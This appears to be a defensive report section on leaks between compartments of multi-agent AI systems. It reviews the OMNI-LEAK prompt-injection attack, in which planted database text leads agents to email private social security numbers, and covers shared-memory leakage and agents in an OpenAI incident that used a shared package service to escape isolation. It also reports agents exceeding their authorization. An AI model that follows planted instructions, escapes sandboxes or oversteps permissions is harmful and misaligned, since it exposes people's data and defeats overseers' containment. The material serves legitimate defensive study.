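Estimates of how far an injection can spread assume that the firm knows every channel between its compartments, but often it doesn't. A diagram of the invoice team may show four sealed workers, but the orchestrator exchanges text with all of them, two may use the same document converter, and whoever maintains the team can log in to everything. Each of these connections is a bridge between compartments, and most bridges exist because somebody needs them, so the usual fix is to narrow them rather than remove them.

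### The orchestrator as go-between

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a small team of agents that looks properly divided. A data agent answers questions from an employee database, a mail agent sends email, and an orchestrator passes work between them. The data agent has no email tool, and the mail agent can't open the database. The database has a public table and a private one that contains social security numbers. The data agent can open the private table only when it is working for a user with permission to see it, so an attacker without that permission can't get the numbers by asking for them.

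The attacker instead plants text in the public table. Later, a user who has permission asks an ordinary question, such as which department Mark works in. The data agent reads the planted text, retrieves the private numbers and passes them to the orchestrator with a request to send them on. The orchestrator treats the request as part of the job and has the mail agent email the numbers to the attacker. No agent exceeds its permissions, and the access control on the private table works as designed.

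Naik and colleagues tested five models from 2025 with ten attacks. Each attack had two versions, one of which used knowledge of the database's layout. They ran each version on three database sizes with five ordinary questions, repeating each combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 runs per model. An attack counted as successful only if the right data reached the attacker's address. The table shows the average number of user questions per successful leak, with ranges covering the three database sizes.

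| Model | Attacker knew the layout | Attacker did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 with the smallest database, no leaks with the others | No leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks |

The figure for o4-mini reflects one success in 3,000 runs. Hiding the layout helped only a little, and database size made no consistent difference.

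Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack and often identified the planted text as suspicious, but it did not protect a team in which it was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini ran the other agents. That team leaked data once in every 6 to 16 questions. The weaker data agent had reworded the planted instruction, so nothing obviously malicious reached the orchestrator. With the models swapped, there were no leaks in four of six conditions and at most one in 84 questions in the other two. A firm that pays for a strong orchestrator and runs cheap models beneath it may therefore be better protected if it swaps them.

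Claude Sonnet 4 also failed in a variant with no mail agent, where the attack was an instruction to copy the private data into the public table. It leaked about once in 78 questions with the smallest database and once in 450 to 500 with the others. Naik and colleagues hypothesize that its training may have taught it to distrust suspicious email addresses. When the same model answered users directly, with no orchestrator, the copying attack never worked. GPT-4.1 leaked roughly three to five times as often with an orchestrator as without one, while Gemini leaked slightly less often with one. A model's record when it works alone therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will behave in a team.

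Naik and colleagues warn that even one leak per 500 questions could expose a 100-person company's data within five days. That assumes everyone asks a question every day, has permission to see the private table and happens to retrieve the planted text. Few firms give everyone that access, so a leak would usually take longer. Newer models would probably resist these ten attacks better. The experiment also tested agents that hand off free text. If they had passed only typed fields, the planted request would have had no obvious way through.

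### Repairs for the orchestrator

One fix is to give the data agent only the access the question requires. Finding out which department Mark works in doesn't require social security numbers, but the data agent was given access to everything its user was entitled to see. The task-based credentials that OpenAI recommends would have blocked access to the private table for that question.

Another is to limit what imported text can make the orchestrator do. In *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, software attaches a source tag to everything a worker brings in. A rule can then require the orchestrator to plan any high-stakes action using only trusted material, or refer the decision to a person. On the invoice team, the orchestrator could still use an amount from Reader's form, but it could not take an email recipient from the form. Multi-CaMeL, described earlier, similarly keeps text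 from tools out of the instructions one agent sends another.

Naik and colleagues recommend cleaning data when it enters the database, monitoring every exchange between agents, and alerting a person to anything suspicious, but they did not test these measures. Their mixed-team result suggests that monitors should read the original text as well as the data agent's summary, because the summary may hide the attack.

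Paul and Nandy also monitor how agents communicate. Their detector starts with a map of which agents should exchange messages, then flags unexpected recipients, unusual message volumes and steps in the wrong order. A map of permitted pairs would not have stopped the OMNI-LEAK attack, because the data agent normally reports to the orchestrator and the orchestrator normally instructs the mail agent. The order of steps is a better sign of the attack, because answering a question about somebody's department should not involve sending an email.

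The orchestrator also needs protection from the machines its workers use. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026), a security study of agents that hunt for software flaws, recommends running the orchestrator and its workers in separate environments and on separate networks, with no shared folders. Workers should return files through one channel that the firm can inspect, and the orchestrator's software should treat everything that arrives through it as potentially malicious.

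### Messages that carry too much

Agents can also carry data across a boundary when nobody is attacking them, by telling each other more than they need to know. For *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) wrote 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate administration to measure how often this happens. A typical scenario contained 29 sensitive facts, but the task required only three. Five models worked through each scenario twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with one worker. Excluding 21 incomplete runs left 4,979 traces, each a record of one model handling one scenario both ways.

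| Where unnecessary sensitive data appeared | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | Not applicable | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | Not applicable | 46.7% |
| Any of these places | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Dividing the work made the final output cleaner, though El Yagoubi and colleagues caution that the coordinator's more structured prompts may explain part of the improvement. But in 41.7 per cent of traces, the final output was clean and the leak was internal, so a firm that checked only final outputs would have missed it. The paper describes this as missing 41.7 per cent of violations, but that figure is a share of all traces. Only 68.9 per cent of traces contained a violation, so an output check would miss 41.7 ÷ 68.9, or about 60 per cent, of the traces with violations.

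These figures measure unnecessary sharing, not theft. In one workflow that El Yagoubi and colleagues audited, a scheduling agent produced a harmless appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to the agent that verified the booking. AgentLeak would count that message as a leak even if no outsider saw it. Such sharing may violate data protection law and gives an attacker more to steal, but it is not itself a breach of confidentiality.

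In the comparison with a single agent, the rise from 43.2 to 68.9 per cent shows that the second agent often holds data its role doesn't require. A firm that estimated the blast radius from that agent's permissions alone would get too low a figure. The rise doesn't show that splitting the work makes theft more likely, because a single agent, though it has no internal messages to inspect, has the whole medical record in its context, where an injection could reach it.

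Attacks had little effect on oversharing. Messages leaked in 69.3 per cent of traces with no attack and 66.3 per cent of those with the strongest attacks. The choice of model made much more difference, with rates from 28.1 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2 per cent for Mistral Large. All five models date from 2024, and current ones may leak less. The study also used only two agents at a time, so it doesn't show whether larger teams overshare more or less.

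Most defences did not address these messages. In a smaller set of scenarios without attacks, a filter on final outputs cut output leakage from 48 to 1 per cent but left internal leakage at 31 per cent. Telling the agents to protect privacy reduced output leakage to 19 per cent but internal leakage only to 29 per cent. El Yagoubi and colleagues then filtered the messages and shared memory directly. In 120 scenarios, internal leakage fell from 31.5 to 2.4 per cent, while task completion fell by 4.7 percentage points.

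That filter used the benchmark's list of the facts each channel was allowed to carry. Most firms have no such list and would have to write one. This is manageable for invoices, where Reader's typed form already serves as the list, but much harder for an investigation, where the facts needed become clear as the work proceeds.

A firm can also keep the real data out of messages. In what Reid and colleagues call reference indirection, agents work with placeholders, and trusted software inserts the real values only when the data leaves the system. The invoice team's agents could discuss "supplier 417" without seeing that supplier's bank details. An injected worker could still name the wrong supplier, so the software has to check that the details belong to the recipient before it fills them in.

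Logs and tool requests can also carry data out of a compartment. In a sample of 100 scenarios per model, agents sent unnecessary sensitive data to outside tools 62 to 86 per cent of the time, and the data appeared in system logs even more often. If support staff or a monitoring agent can read a log, they can see data from every compartment that writes to it. Firms can limit who reads each log and replace sensitive values before saving it.

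### Memory that several agents share

Text in a shared memory can reach every agent that searches it, possibly months later, whereas a message usually goes to one recipient. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, cites evidence that planted text spreads more readily when agents share a memory than when each has its own.

*GateMem* (2026) tests whether an agent can manage a memory shared by several people. Its 91 long episodes are set in hospitals, offices, schools and households, and contain 2,218 test questions. Some come from people who are entitled to an answer, some from people who are not, and some ask for information a user has told the agent to forget. In the medical episodes, for instance, a relative is allowed to learn the time of an appointment but not the test results.

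The benchmark combines the three abilities into one score:

score = U × (1 − A) × (1 − F).

U is the share of legitimate questions the agent answers properly, A is the share of unauthorised questions on which it fails to protect the information, and F is the share of deleted items it fails to forget. An agent with U at 90 per cent and both A and F at 10 per cent would score 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. Multiplying prevents an agent from scoring high by answering everything or refusing everything.

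The tests used six models, including GPT-5.4, with several kinds of memory. No combination did well on all three measures. Giving the model the whole history often produced the best score but used many tokens. Systems that retrieved selected memories used fewer tokens but still revealed unauthorised or deleted information. Five of the six models are newer than those tested in AgentLeak, so better models alone have not solved the problem.

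*AIM* (2026) proposes filtering memories in the search index instead of relying on the model that answers the question to decide what to reveal. Each memory is labelled with who may see it, and the index returns only those that the current user may see, so the agent can't reveal a private memory it never received. The weak point is the labelling, which AIM leaves to a language model to spare users the work. If that model marks a private memory as shared, the index will return it for users who shouldn't see it.

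The invoice firm can avoid most of this by giving each compartment its own memory and labelling records by where they came from. Anything Researcher saves would go into Researcher's store, which Ledger would not be allowed to search. If Ledger needs a supplier's registration number that Researcher found, ordinary software could copy that one field. When the firm deletes something, it also has to find the summaries and copies that other agents made. GateMem tests whether an agent will still reveal deleted information, but not whether every copy is gone.

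### Services that agents share

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's supposedly isolated agents used a shared package service both to communicate with each other and to get out of their isolated environments. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry security group, observed that the service had broader access than it needed.

The agents had no direct internet access, so a review that looked only at each sandbox's own connections would have found nothing wrong. OpenAI's technical report on the incident therefore sets out a plan that covers indirect routes as well:

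- **Outbound access.** Research systems may connect only to a short list of approved destinations, and OpenAI is closing other routes through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private links. High-risk workloads may have no internet access, direct or indirect, except through a service that supplies cached pages for specific jobs.
- **Separate layers.** High-risk code runs in virtual machines. One set of network controls surrounds each sandbox and an independent set surrounds the whole computing cluster, so a failure in one should not open the other.
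- **Fixed boundaries.** Neither an agent's code nor a compromised service should be able to change the network rules that confine it.
- **Supporting services.** OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing any service that agents can still reach, so that none offers a less protected way out.
- **Testing.** OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to look for weaknesses in these controls regularly.

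The plan assumes that an attacker or an agent will eventually break into one of these parts, including through a flaw nobody knew about. This is sounder than trusting a service because it belongs to the firm. When OpenAI published the plan in August 2026, some of the work was still under way and some research was still on hold.

OpenAI also changed how its staff respond to warnings. An internal team had seen some of the unauthorised communication in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. Under the new rules, responders to a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

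The invoice firm might have a more ordinary version of this problem. Suppose Reader and Researcher both use a service that converts documents to plain text. If the service keeps files where either worker can find them, Researcher can leave text for Reader. If it can fetch documents from the web, Reader can use it to reach sites that its own allowlist blocks. As with Claude Cowork's approved domain, permission to use a service includes whatever that service will do for the agent. The firm could run a separate copy of the converter for each worker, delete the files after each job and block the converter's own internet access.

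### The agent that inspected every machine

Administrators need access to several compartments, and their tools often have it permanently. Tony, the AI agent that checked and repaired security settings across the healthcare fleet, could log in to all nine machines and manage audit log settings. Maiti acknowledges that this access made Tony the most valuable target in the fleet.

Tony's work included searching other agents' files and command histories. Some of that material may have come from outsiders, so text planted on one machine could reach Tony, which had access to all nine. Sealing the other agents off from one another would not prevent this.

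Maiti restricted Tony's cloud account to fleet management and recorded Tony's actions in logs it could not change or delete, which limited the damage it could do. These measures help investigators and stop Tony from granting itself some further powers, but Tony can still access the machines. In the planned architecture, audit agents may still connect to every machine and to the cloud metadata service, which often supplies temporary credentials.

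Maiti suggests replacing the agent with an ordinary scanner, or separating the part that finds problems from the part that fixes them. The scanner looks like the better choice for most of Tony's work, because ordinary software can find exposed keys, compare settings and check file permissions, and it won't follow instructions it finds in a file. If the firm wants a language model to interpret the results, the model can read a short report and needs no login of its own.

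### Settings that drift and exceptions that stay

Routine maintenance can undo even a well-designed boundary. Maiti found that machines in the healthcare fleet ran different software versions and had different security controls. If a company fixes eight machines and misses the ninth, the ninth remains exposed even though the design document is still correct.

Agents add a kind of drift that ordinary monitoring can miss. *KYA* (2026), which describes a system for checking agents' identities and policies, notes that editing one line of an agent's instructions can change its policy without leaving a trace in its activity logs. The system calculates a digital fingerprint from 18 settings, including the instructions, tools, model and access level. If any setting changes, so does the fingerprint, and the system shows an operator what is different. It also compares the human approval the settings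 require with what happens when the agent runs. For example, an agent that is supposed to get approval for every payment but regularly pays without it would stand out.

The fingerprint covers only the firm's own settings, so it won't show when a model provider changes the model or somebody edits a document the agent consults. Anthropic notes that a tool hosted by another company can also change its behaviour after a customer has approved it. Firms should therefore repeat their tests periodically, even when their own settings have not changed.

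*AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes keeping a versioned record of everything an agent may access, remember and change. The firm compares each new version with the last before putting it into use. After an incident, investigators can also use the record to check whether the agent had the authority to do what it did.

Temporary exceptions weaken the boundary more slowly. Maiti lists them among the difficulties of running network allowlists, because agents under development sometimes briefly need access to a new destination. If nobody removes the entry afterwards, the access remains. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) warns that individually reasonable additions can accumulate into excessive access. A reviewer who approves each request on its merits may never notice how much access has accumulated.

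The simplest fix is to give every exception an owner and an expiry date, so access ends unless somebody renews it. Software doesn't always make this easy. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and found that few let users change or revoke permissions they'd already granted, although most of the five commercial agents it examined did.

People can also mistakenly start an agent with the wrong protections. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running internal agents with weaker safeguards. The invoice firm could similarly let a worker connect to the supplier database only if the worker's current settings match an approved version.

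Agents may overstep their authority even when the settings stay the same. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) ran each task four times and checked whether agents stayed within their permitted data, tools, scope and time. On tasks where an agent overstepped at least once, it did so in about 83 to 86 per cent of runs on average. Because the behaviour usually recurs, a firm has a good chance of finding it by running typical jobs a few times before deployment.

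### A test prompt in a Slack thread

People connect compartments when they copy text from one to another. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the malicious prompt reached one employee by email. After staff posted it in Slack to discuss it, company agents with no connection to the exercise could read it.

The distinctive string that Anthropic added to the thread could show that an agent had picked up the prompt, but could not prevent an agent from doing so. It is safer to store such text where agents can't search, and colleagues can usually discuss an attack from a description instead of the prompt itself.

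The same thing could happen at the invoice firm with no security team involved. An employee who receives a suspicious invoice might forward it to the accounts mailbox and ask whether it looks genuine. Reader would then receive it as an email from a colleague. If the firm trusts internal mail more than outside mail, forwarding would make the planted text more trusted. The firm could give staff a reporting address that no agent reads, and have its software treat a forwarded attachment as coming from the original sender.

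### A reviewer's checklist

Someone reviewing a team for bridges should look at it while it runs, because a diagram shows only the channels that its designers intended.

1. **Map the live system.** Start from the current credentials, network rules, shared folders and tool settings. Compare them with the approved versions and explain every difference.
2. **List writers and readers.** Do this for each folder, database, cache, queue, log and memory. If an agent in one compartment can write somewhere and an agent in another can read it, treat that place as a bridge.
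3. **Check what shared services can reach.** Include their own internet access and any privileges they hold on other systems, and check whether one user of the service can leave something for another.
4. **Follow free text to its last reader.** A comment on Reader's form may pass through the orchestrator and a payment draft before it reaches Mailer.
5. **Read a sample of real hand-offs.** Mark each fact that the recipient did not need, including facts in task descriptions and tool requests.
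6. **Find everyone with access to several compartments.** This includes administrators, support staff, backup software and audit agents, as well as the orchestrator.
7. **Review exceptions together.** Each needs an owner, a reason and an expiry date, but the reviewer should also consider what they permit in combination.
8. **Ask where staff put suspicious material.** Check whether agents can search those mailboxes, chat channels and ticket systems.
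9. **Reconstruct whole jobs.** *SafeFlow* (2026), which tracks information through teams of agents, describes cases in which every step passes its own check and the danger appears only when the steps are put together. If another company's agents take part, both companies have to test the combined system.
10. **Plant harmless markers and search for them.** Put a different made-up fact in each compartment, run ordinary jobs and look for it everywhere else. Search for the meaning as well as the exact words: in AgentLeak, 82 per cent of the leaks that the researchers detected were paraphrases or other disclosures that simple pattern matching had missed.

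## What confinement costs in completed work, money and visibility

Closing a bridge or removing a permission may also stop work the firm wants done. This report has already described some of these losses, such as the tasks lost to Muruaga's forbidden combinations and the healthy work paused by full quarantine. Network, file and privilege limits also have drawbacks, even when nobody is attacking.

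### Twelve programming agents under three policies

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured this price for programming agents. They work at the company Accomplish AI, which funded the study. Their software, Boundary-Bench, adds operating-system restrictions to Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent completes by typing commands, such as compiling a program or setting up a web server. They tested twelve pairs of a model and a harness, with three runs per task under each of three policies, for a total of 9,612 runs:

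- Under the open policy, the agent had an administrator's privileges, full network access and a writable filesystem.
- Under the non-root policy, it lost the administrator's privileges but kept its network access.
- Under the strict policy, it could also reach only 205 listed domains, write only to a few working folders, and had no way to regain privileges.

Nobody told the agents about the limits, so each one looked to them like an ordinary error, such as a refused web request. Under the strict policy, all twelve pairs completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. The table shows five of these pairs, with the last column calculated from the other columns.

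| Model and harness | Tasks completed, open → strict | Cost of all 89 tasks, open → strict | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 83.9% → 74.2% | $45.59 → $58.88 | $0.61 → $0.89 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 71.9% → 53.9% | $13.28 → $15.41 | $0.21 → $0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 73.4% → 55.1% | $113.89 → $138.21 | $1.74 → $2.82 |
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 79.0% → 67.8% | $316.44 → $375.30 | $4.50 → $6.22 |
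| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | 82.0% → 74.9% | $46.20 → $123.49 | $0.63 → $1.85 |

Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 points, and its cost rose by 21.4 per cent. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 points, but its cost rose by 167.3 per cent. The drop also depended on the harness. When Davidovich and colleagues ran Grok 4.5 in Codex, its success rate fell by 13.9 points. With three runs per task, small differences between model-harness pairs may be due to chance.

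### Where the failures and the extra spending came from

Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible under the strict policy. Six require the agent to write to a protected folder, and the seventh needs a file from Hugging Face, which was not on the list of domains. The other 82 could still be solved. The benchmark's own solution worked unchanged for 50, and Davidovich and colleagues wrote new solutions for the other 32. They also corrected five automatic checks that looked for a tool only in its usual place. The table gives the results for the 82 solvable tasks with the corrected checks.

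| Result | Open | Non-root | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

The agents rarely gave up. About 59 per cent of the extra failures were timeouts and 37 per cent were wrong solutions. The researchers also ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times under the strict policy on each of two tasks and read every transcript. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks, and the extra cost came almost entirely from workarounds, such as rebuilding a set of tools from source code. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones. The success rate held at 84 per cent on one task and fell from 90 to 29 per cent on the other.

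Seven impossible tasks accounted for 60 per cent of Grok 4.5's total cost increase, with their combined cost rising from about $1.30 to $48. On the other 82 tasks, its cost rose by 68 per cent and its success rate fell by only 2.4 points. A spending cap on each task would have prevented some of this waste. Telling the agents about the limits in advance might also have helped, but Davidovich and colleagues did not test that.

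Among the solvable tasks, the losses were also concentrated in the 32 that needed a new solution, where success fell from 70.3 to 54.5 per cent. On the 50 whose original solution still worked, it fell from 73.8 to 71.8 per cent, which could easily be chance. A firm can therefore estimate the loss of completed work before it pays for any agent runs, by replaying known solutions under the planned restrictions. Reader and Ledger install no software and need no administrator's privileges, so their work probably resembles the 50 tasks more than the 32.

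### The price of the network limits alone

Boundary-Bench can't isolate the effect of the network limits, because the strict policy introduces them together with the file limits and further privilege limits. On the 82 solvable tasks, removing administrator privileges lowered success by 5.6 points, and the strict policy then lowered it by another 1.8. The network limits might have accounted for more of the loss if the researchers had introduced them first, because an agent that can't install a package without administrator privileges has already failed, whether or not the network would have let it download the package.

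The list of allowed domains was also broad. It included GitHub, the main software registries and every address under Amazon's cloud domain, all of which PromptArmor warns can carry stolen data. A tighter list would protect more but probably cost more. Davidovich and colleagues measured only the cost of the restrictions, not their effect on security.

In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the effects of individual restrictions by switching one setting at a time on or off in six programming products, all using the model GLM-5.2. Every task contained an attack, and separate checks recorded how much of the legitimate work and how much of the attack succeeded.

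| Restriction | Legitimate checks passed, off → on | Attack checks that succeeded, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 90.9% → 66.4% | 57.1% → 0.8% |
| Read-only mode | 69.8% → 35.8% | 8.3% → 0.8% |
| File access limited to permitted paths | 81.6% → 81.9% | 95.0% → 46.9% |
| Only listed commands allowed | 99.2% → 97.7% | 98.1% → 50.0% |
| Listed dangerous commands blocked | 94.6% → 99.8% | 41.7% → 1.3% |

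Each restriction was tested on different tasks, so the restrictions can't be ranked from the table. It does show how much the loss of completed work depends on what a job needs. Network isolation reduced passes on legitimate checks by 162, and 161 of those checks covered steps that required the network. Passes on local code checks fell from 437 to 436 out of 480. The two network tasks depended on outside services, and a job with fewer such steps should lose less. Similarly, an agent that had to change files completed far less work in read-only mode, but almost as much as usual when it was limited to permitted paths.

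Blocking dangerous commands increased the legitimate work completed, because some attacks had spoiled the results. In one task, the attack put a secret signing key into a report that was not supposed to contain it. A test without attacks would not show this benefit.

Singh and Srinivasa (2026) found a similar pattern in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, a small study of one model. With no network, harmless tasks succeeded in only 6 of 8 runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another, and every failed run needed to upload something. A program outside the sandbox could restore the work by sending approved uploads, but it also let secrets out. In a further test, a rule that accepted only an exact text stopped both attacks but also rejected two harmless reports with different formatting. When the researchers made the rule ignore those differences, both reports went through and the attacks still failed. Some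 of the lost work therefore comes from crude rules, and a firm can reduce that loss by spending more on writing them.

### Fewer interruptions and unattended work

Confinement may also save time. In Anthropic's internal use, it cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84 per cent, but the company does not report how many minutes developers saved or whether they check the remaining prompts more carefully. Cursor also says its sandbox lets commands run with fewer interruptions, but gives no figure.

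If the boundary is tight enough, a firm can drop all approvals. Anthropic publishes a ready-made container for Claude Code so that the agent can run unattended. This may matter more than saving people clicks, because an agent that doesn't wait for approval can work overnight.

In tests by Zhu and colleagues, agents passed 77.1 per cent of legitimate checks when a second model reviewed permission requests, and 95.4 per cent with automatic approval. But automatic approval also raised the success rate of attacks from 29.2 to 95.6 per cent. The change in legitimate checks passed ranged from a gain of 44.6 percentage points in Qwen Code to a loss of 0.8 in Claude Code. A firm that drops approvals therefore needs a boundary that stops the attacks the reviewer would have stopped. The invoice firm should still require approval for payments, because a sandbox can't detect a false account number.

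### Overheads of gVisor and virtual machines

Stronger sandboxes use more computing resources, but agents spend much of their time waiting for a model to respond. For the healthcare fleet, Maiti reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, while a model call takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so the connection delay adds at most 1 per cent. Reading files in sequence is 20 to 40 per cent slower, which Maiti says makes no meaningful difference to response times. Maiti does not explain how the figures were measured, and gVisor was still part of the planned design, so they may not describe the fleet in daily use.

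Confinement may hinder agents that compile software more than other agents. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a lighter sandbox for agents' code, notes that gVisor can slow down or break build tools that depend on unusual details of system calls. Virtual machines need more memory and start more slowly than containers, according to *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), an account of the sandboxes DeepSeek uses to train agents.

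The delay also depends on how often the firm starts a sandbox. A small virtual machine can start in a few hundred milliseconds, which is minor for a worker that handles a whole invoice but large if every 50-millisecond script gets a new machine.

### What the customer's security software can't see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to watch programs and files for signs of an intrusion. When corporate security teams evaluated Claude Cowork, they found that their EDR software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, because the boundary that isolates the agent's code from the rest of the computer also blocks the security software. The software detects the virtual machine only as a single process.

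This could give intruders a place to hide. The security software company Elastic has a detection rule, *Claude Cowork VM Boot Image Tamper*, that alerts defenders if any program other than Claude changes the files from which the virtual machine starts. Those files are outside the virtual machine, where EDR software can still monitor them.

Anthropic has restored part of the missing visibility. In June 2026, its *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* said that audit logs, data exports and the Compliance API (which gives customers records of their staff's use) all left out Cowork. The Compliance API now includes Cowork, but audit logs still left it out in September, according to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026).

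Administrators can also receive the live stream of events described in Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*. The stream lists each tool call, whether it succeeded and whether the user approved it. Cowork sends nothing until an administrator sets a destination, and current versions leave out prompts, responses and tool inputs by default. If the invoice team ran on Cowork and the firm set a destination but kept the other defaults, the firm could see that Ledger had used its drafting tool but not which account number it had entered. Administrators can add this content for some sessions, but the log would then hold confidential data from several compartments and become a bridge between them.

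The stream also depends on Cowork to report its own activity, whereas EDR software observes programs independently. *Tracekit Box* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, a system that runs each job in its own virtual machine and signs a record of every decision about what may leave, so that an outsider can check the record later.

Even in a complete record of blocked requests, a hijacked agent's attempt to send data out could be hard to spot among many harmless refusals. In Boundary-Bench, runs that hit the network limit at least once averaged 10.5 refused requests, partly because software installers retry automatically.

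### Why the agent loop left the virtual machine

Anthropic moved Cowork's agent loop out of its virtual machine and onto the user's computer because, when the machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working and the user couldn't ask Claude what had gone wrong. Now Claude can still answer and help fix the fault. Anthropic also moved out the locally installed tool servers, because they were harder to audit inside the machine, updates to the machine could break them, and some needed a database or another program on the host.

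Shell commands and any code that Claude writes still run inside the virtual machine. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says that the virtual machine filters its own network traffic, restricts system calls and keeps sessions apart. But in local sessions, Claude's tools for editing files and fetching web pages now run outside it, on the user's computer, where the application's permission system checks them. Anthropic's claim that moving these tools had minimal effect on security is therefore strongest for code. An injected instruction to change a file in a connected folder may never reach the virtual machine, in which case the application has to stop it.

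The machine may also be less secure than it looks. Techzine reported that researchers at Accomplish AI, the company behind Boundary-Bench, had found a way out of the machine, and that Anthropic had not released a specific fix.

Since July 2026, new Cowork sessions have run on Anthropic's servers by default, where the loop and the code again share a temporary sandbox. All traffic leaves through a proxy that the sandbox can't change, and passwords for connected services are kept outside the sandbox. Existing desktop customers can still run sessions locally. With the cloud design, Anthropic doesn't have to choose between a reliable loop and a sealed one on the user's computer, but any local file the agent opens is sent to Anthropic's servers. The customer's EDR software also can't monitor those cloud sessions.

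### Tests that would settle the price

None of these tests of network, file and privilege limits used a team of agents. The closest evidence for teams is the multi-CaMeL experiment, which measured the drawbacks only of separating instructions from data. For the invoice team, the firm would also want to know the drawbacks of separate allowlists, separate credentials and typed forms, individually and together.

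It could run the same jobs with every combination of these three restrictions, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the team. The combinations matter because restrictions can overlap, as the network and privilege limits may have done in Boundary-Bench. That software already offers three settings each for the network, files and privileges, or 27 combinations, of which Davidovich and colleagues tested three.

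Suppose an unrestricted team completes 70 per cent of its jobs. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 65 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the firm's test would need about 1,400 runs with a restriction and 1,400 without it. Each restriction is on in half of the eight versions, so the same 2,800 runs, or 350 per version, would be enough to estimate the average effect of each of the three restrictions. Measuring how they interact would take more runs.

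The jobs should match the firm's real work, including routine invoices, unusual ones and disputes, because the burden of confinement depends heavily on how often a job needs something the firm has blocked. The firm should tell the agents about the limits in some runs and not in others. For each version, it should record completed jobs, the model bill and how often harmless planted instructions get through. It should also count the hours staff spend approving requests, repairing failed jobs and updating allowlists. Boundary-Bench and HarnessSecurity-Bench don't count those hours, which could cost a small firm more than the extra tokens.
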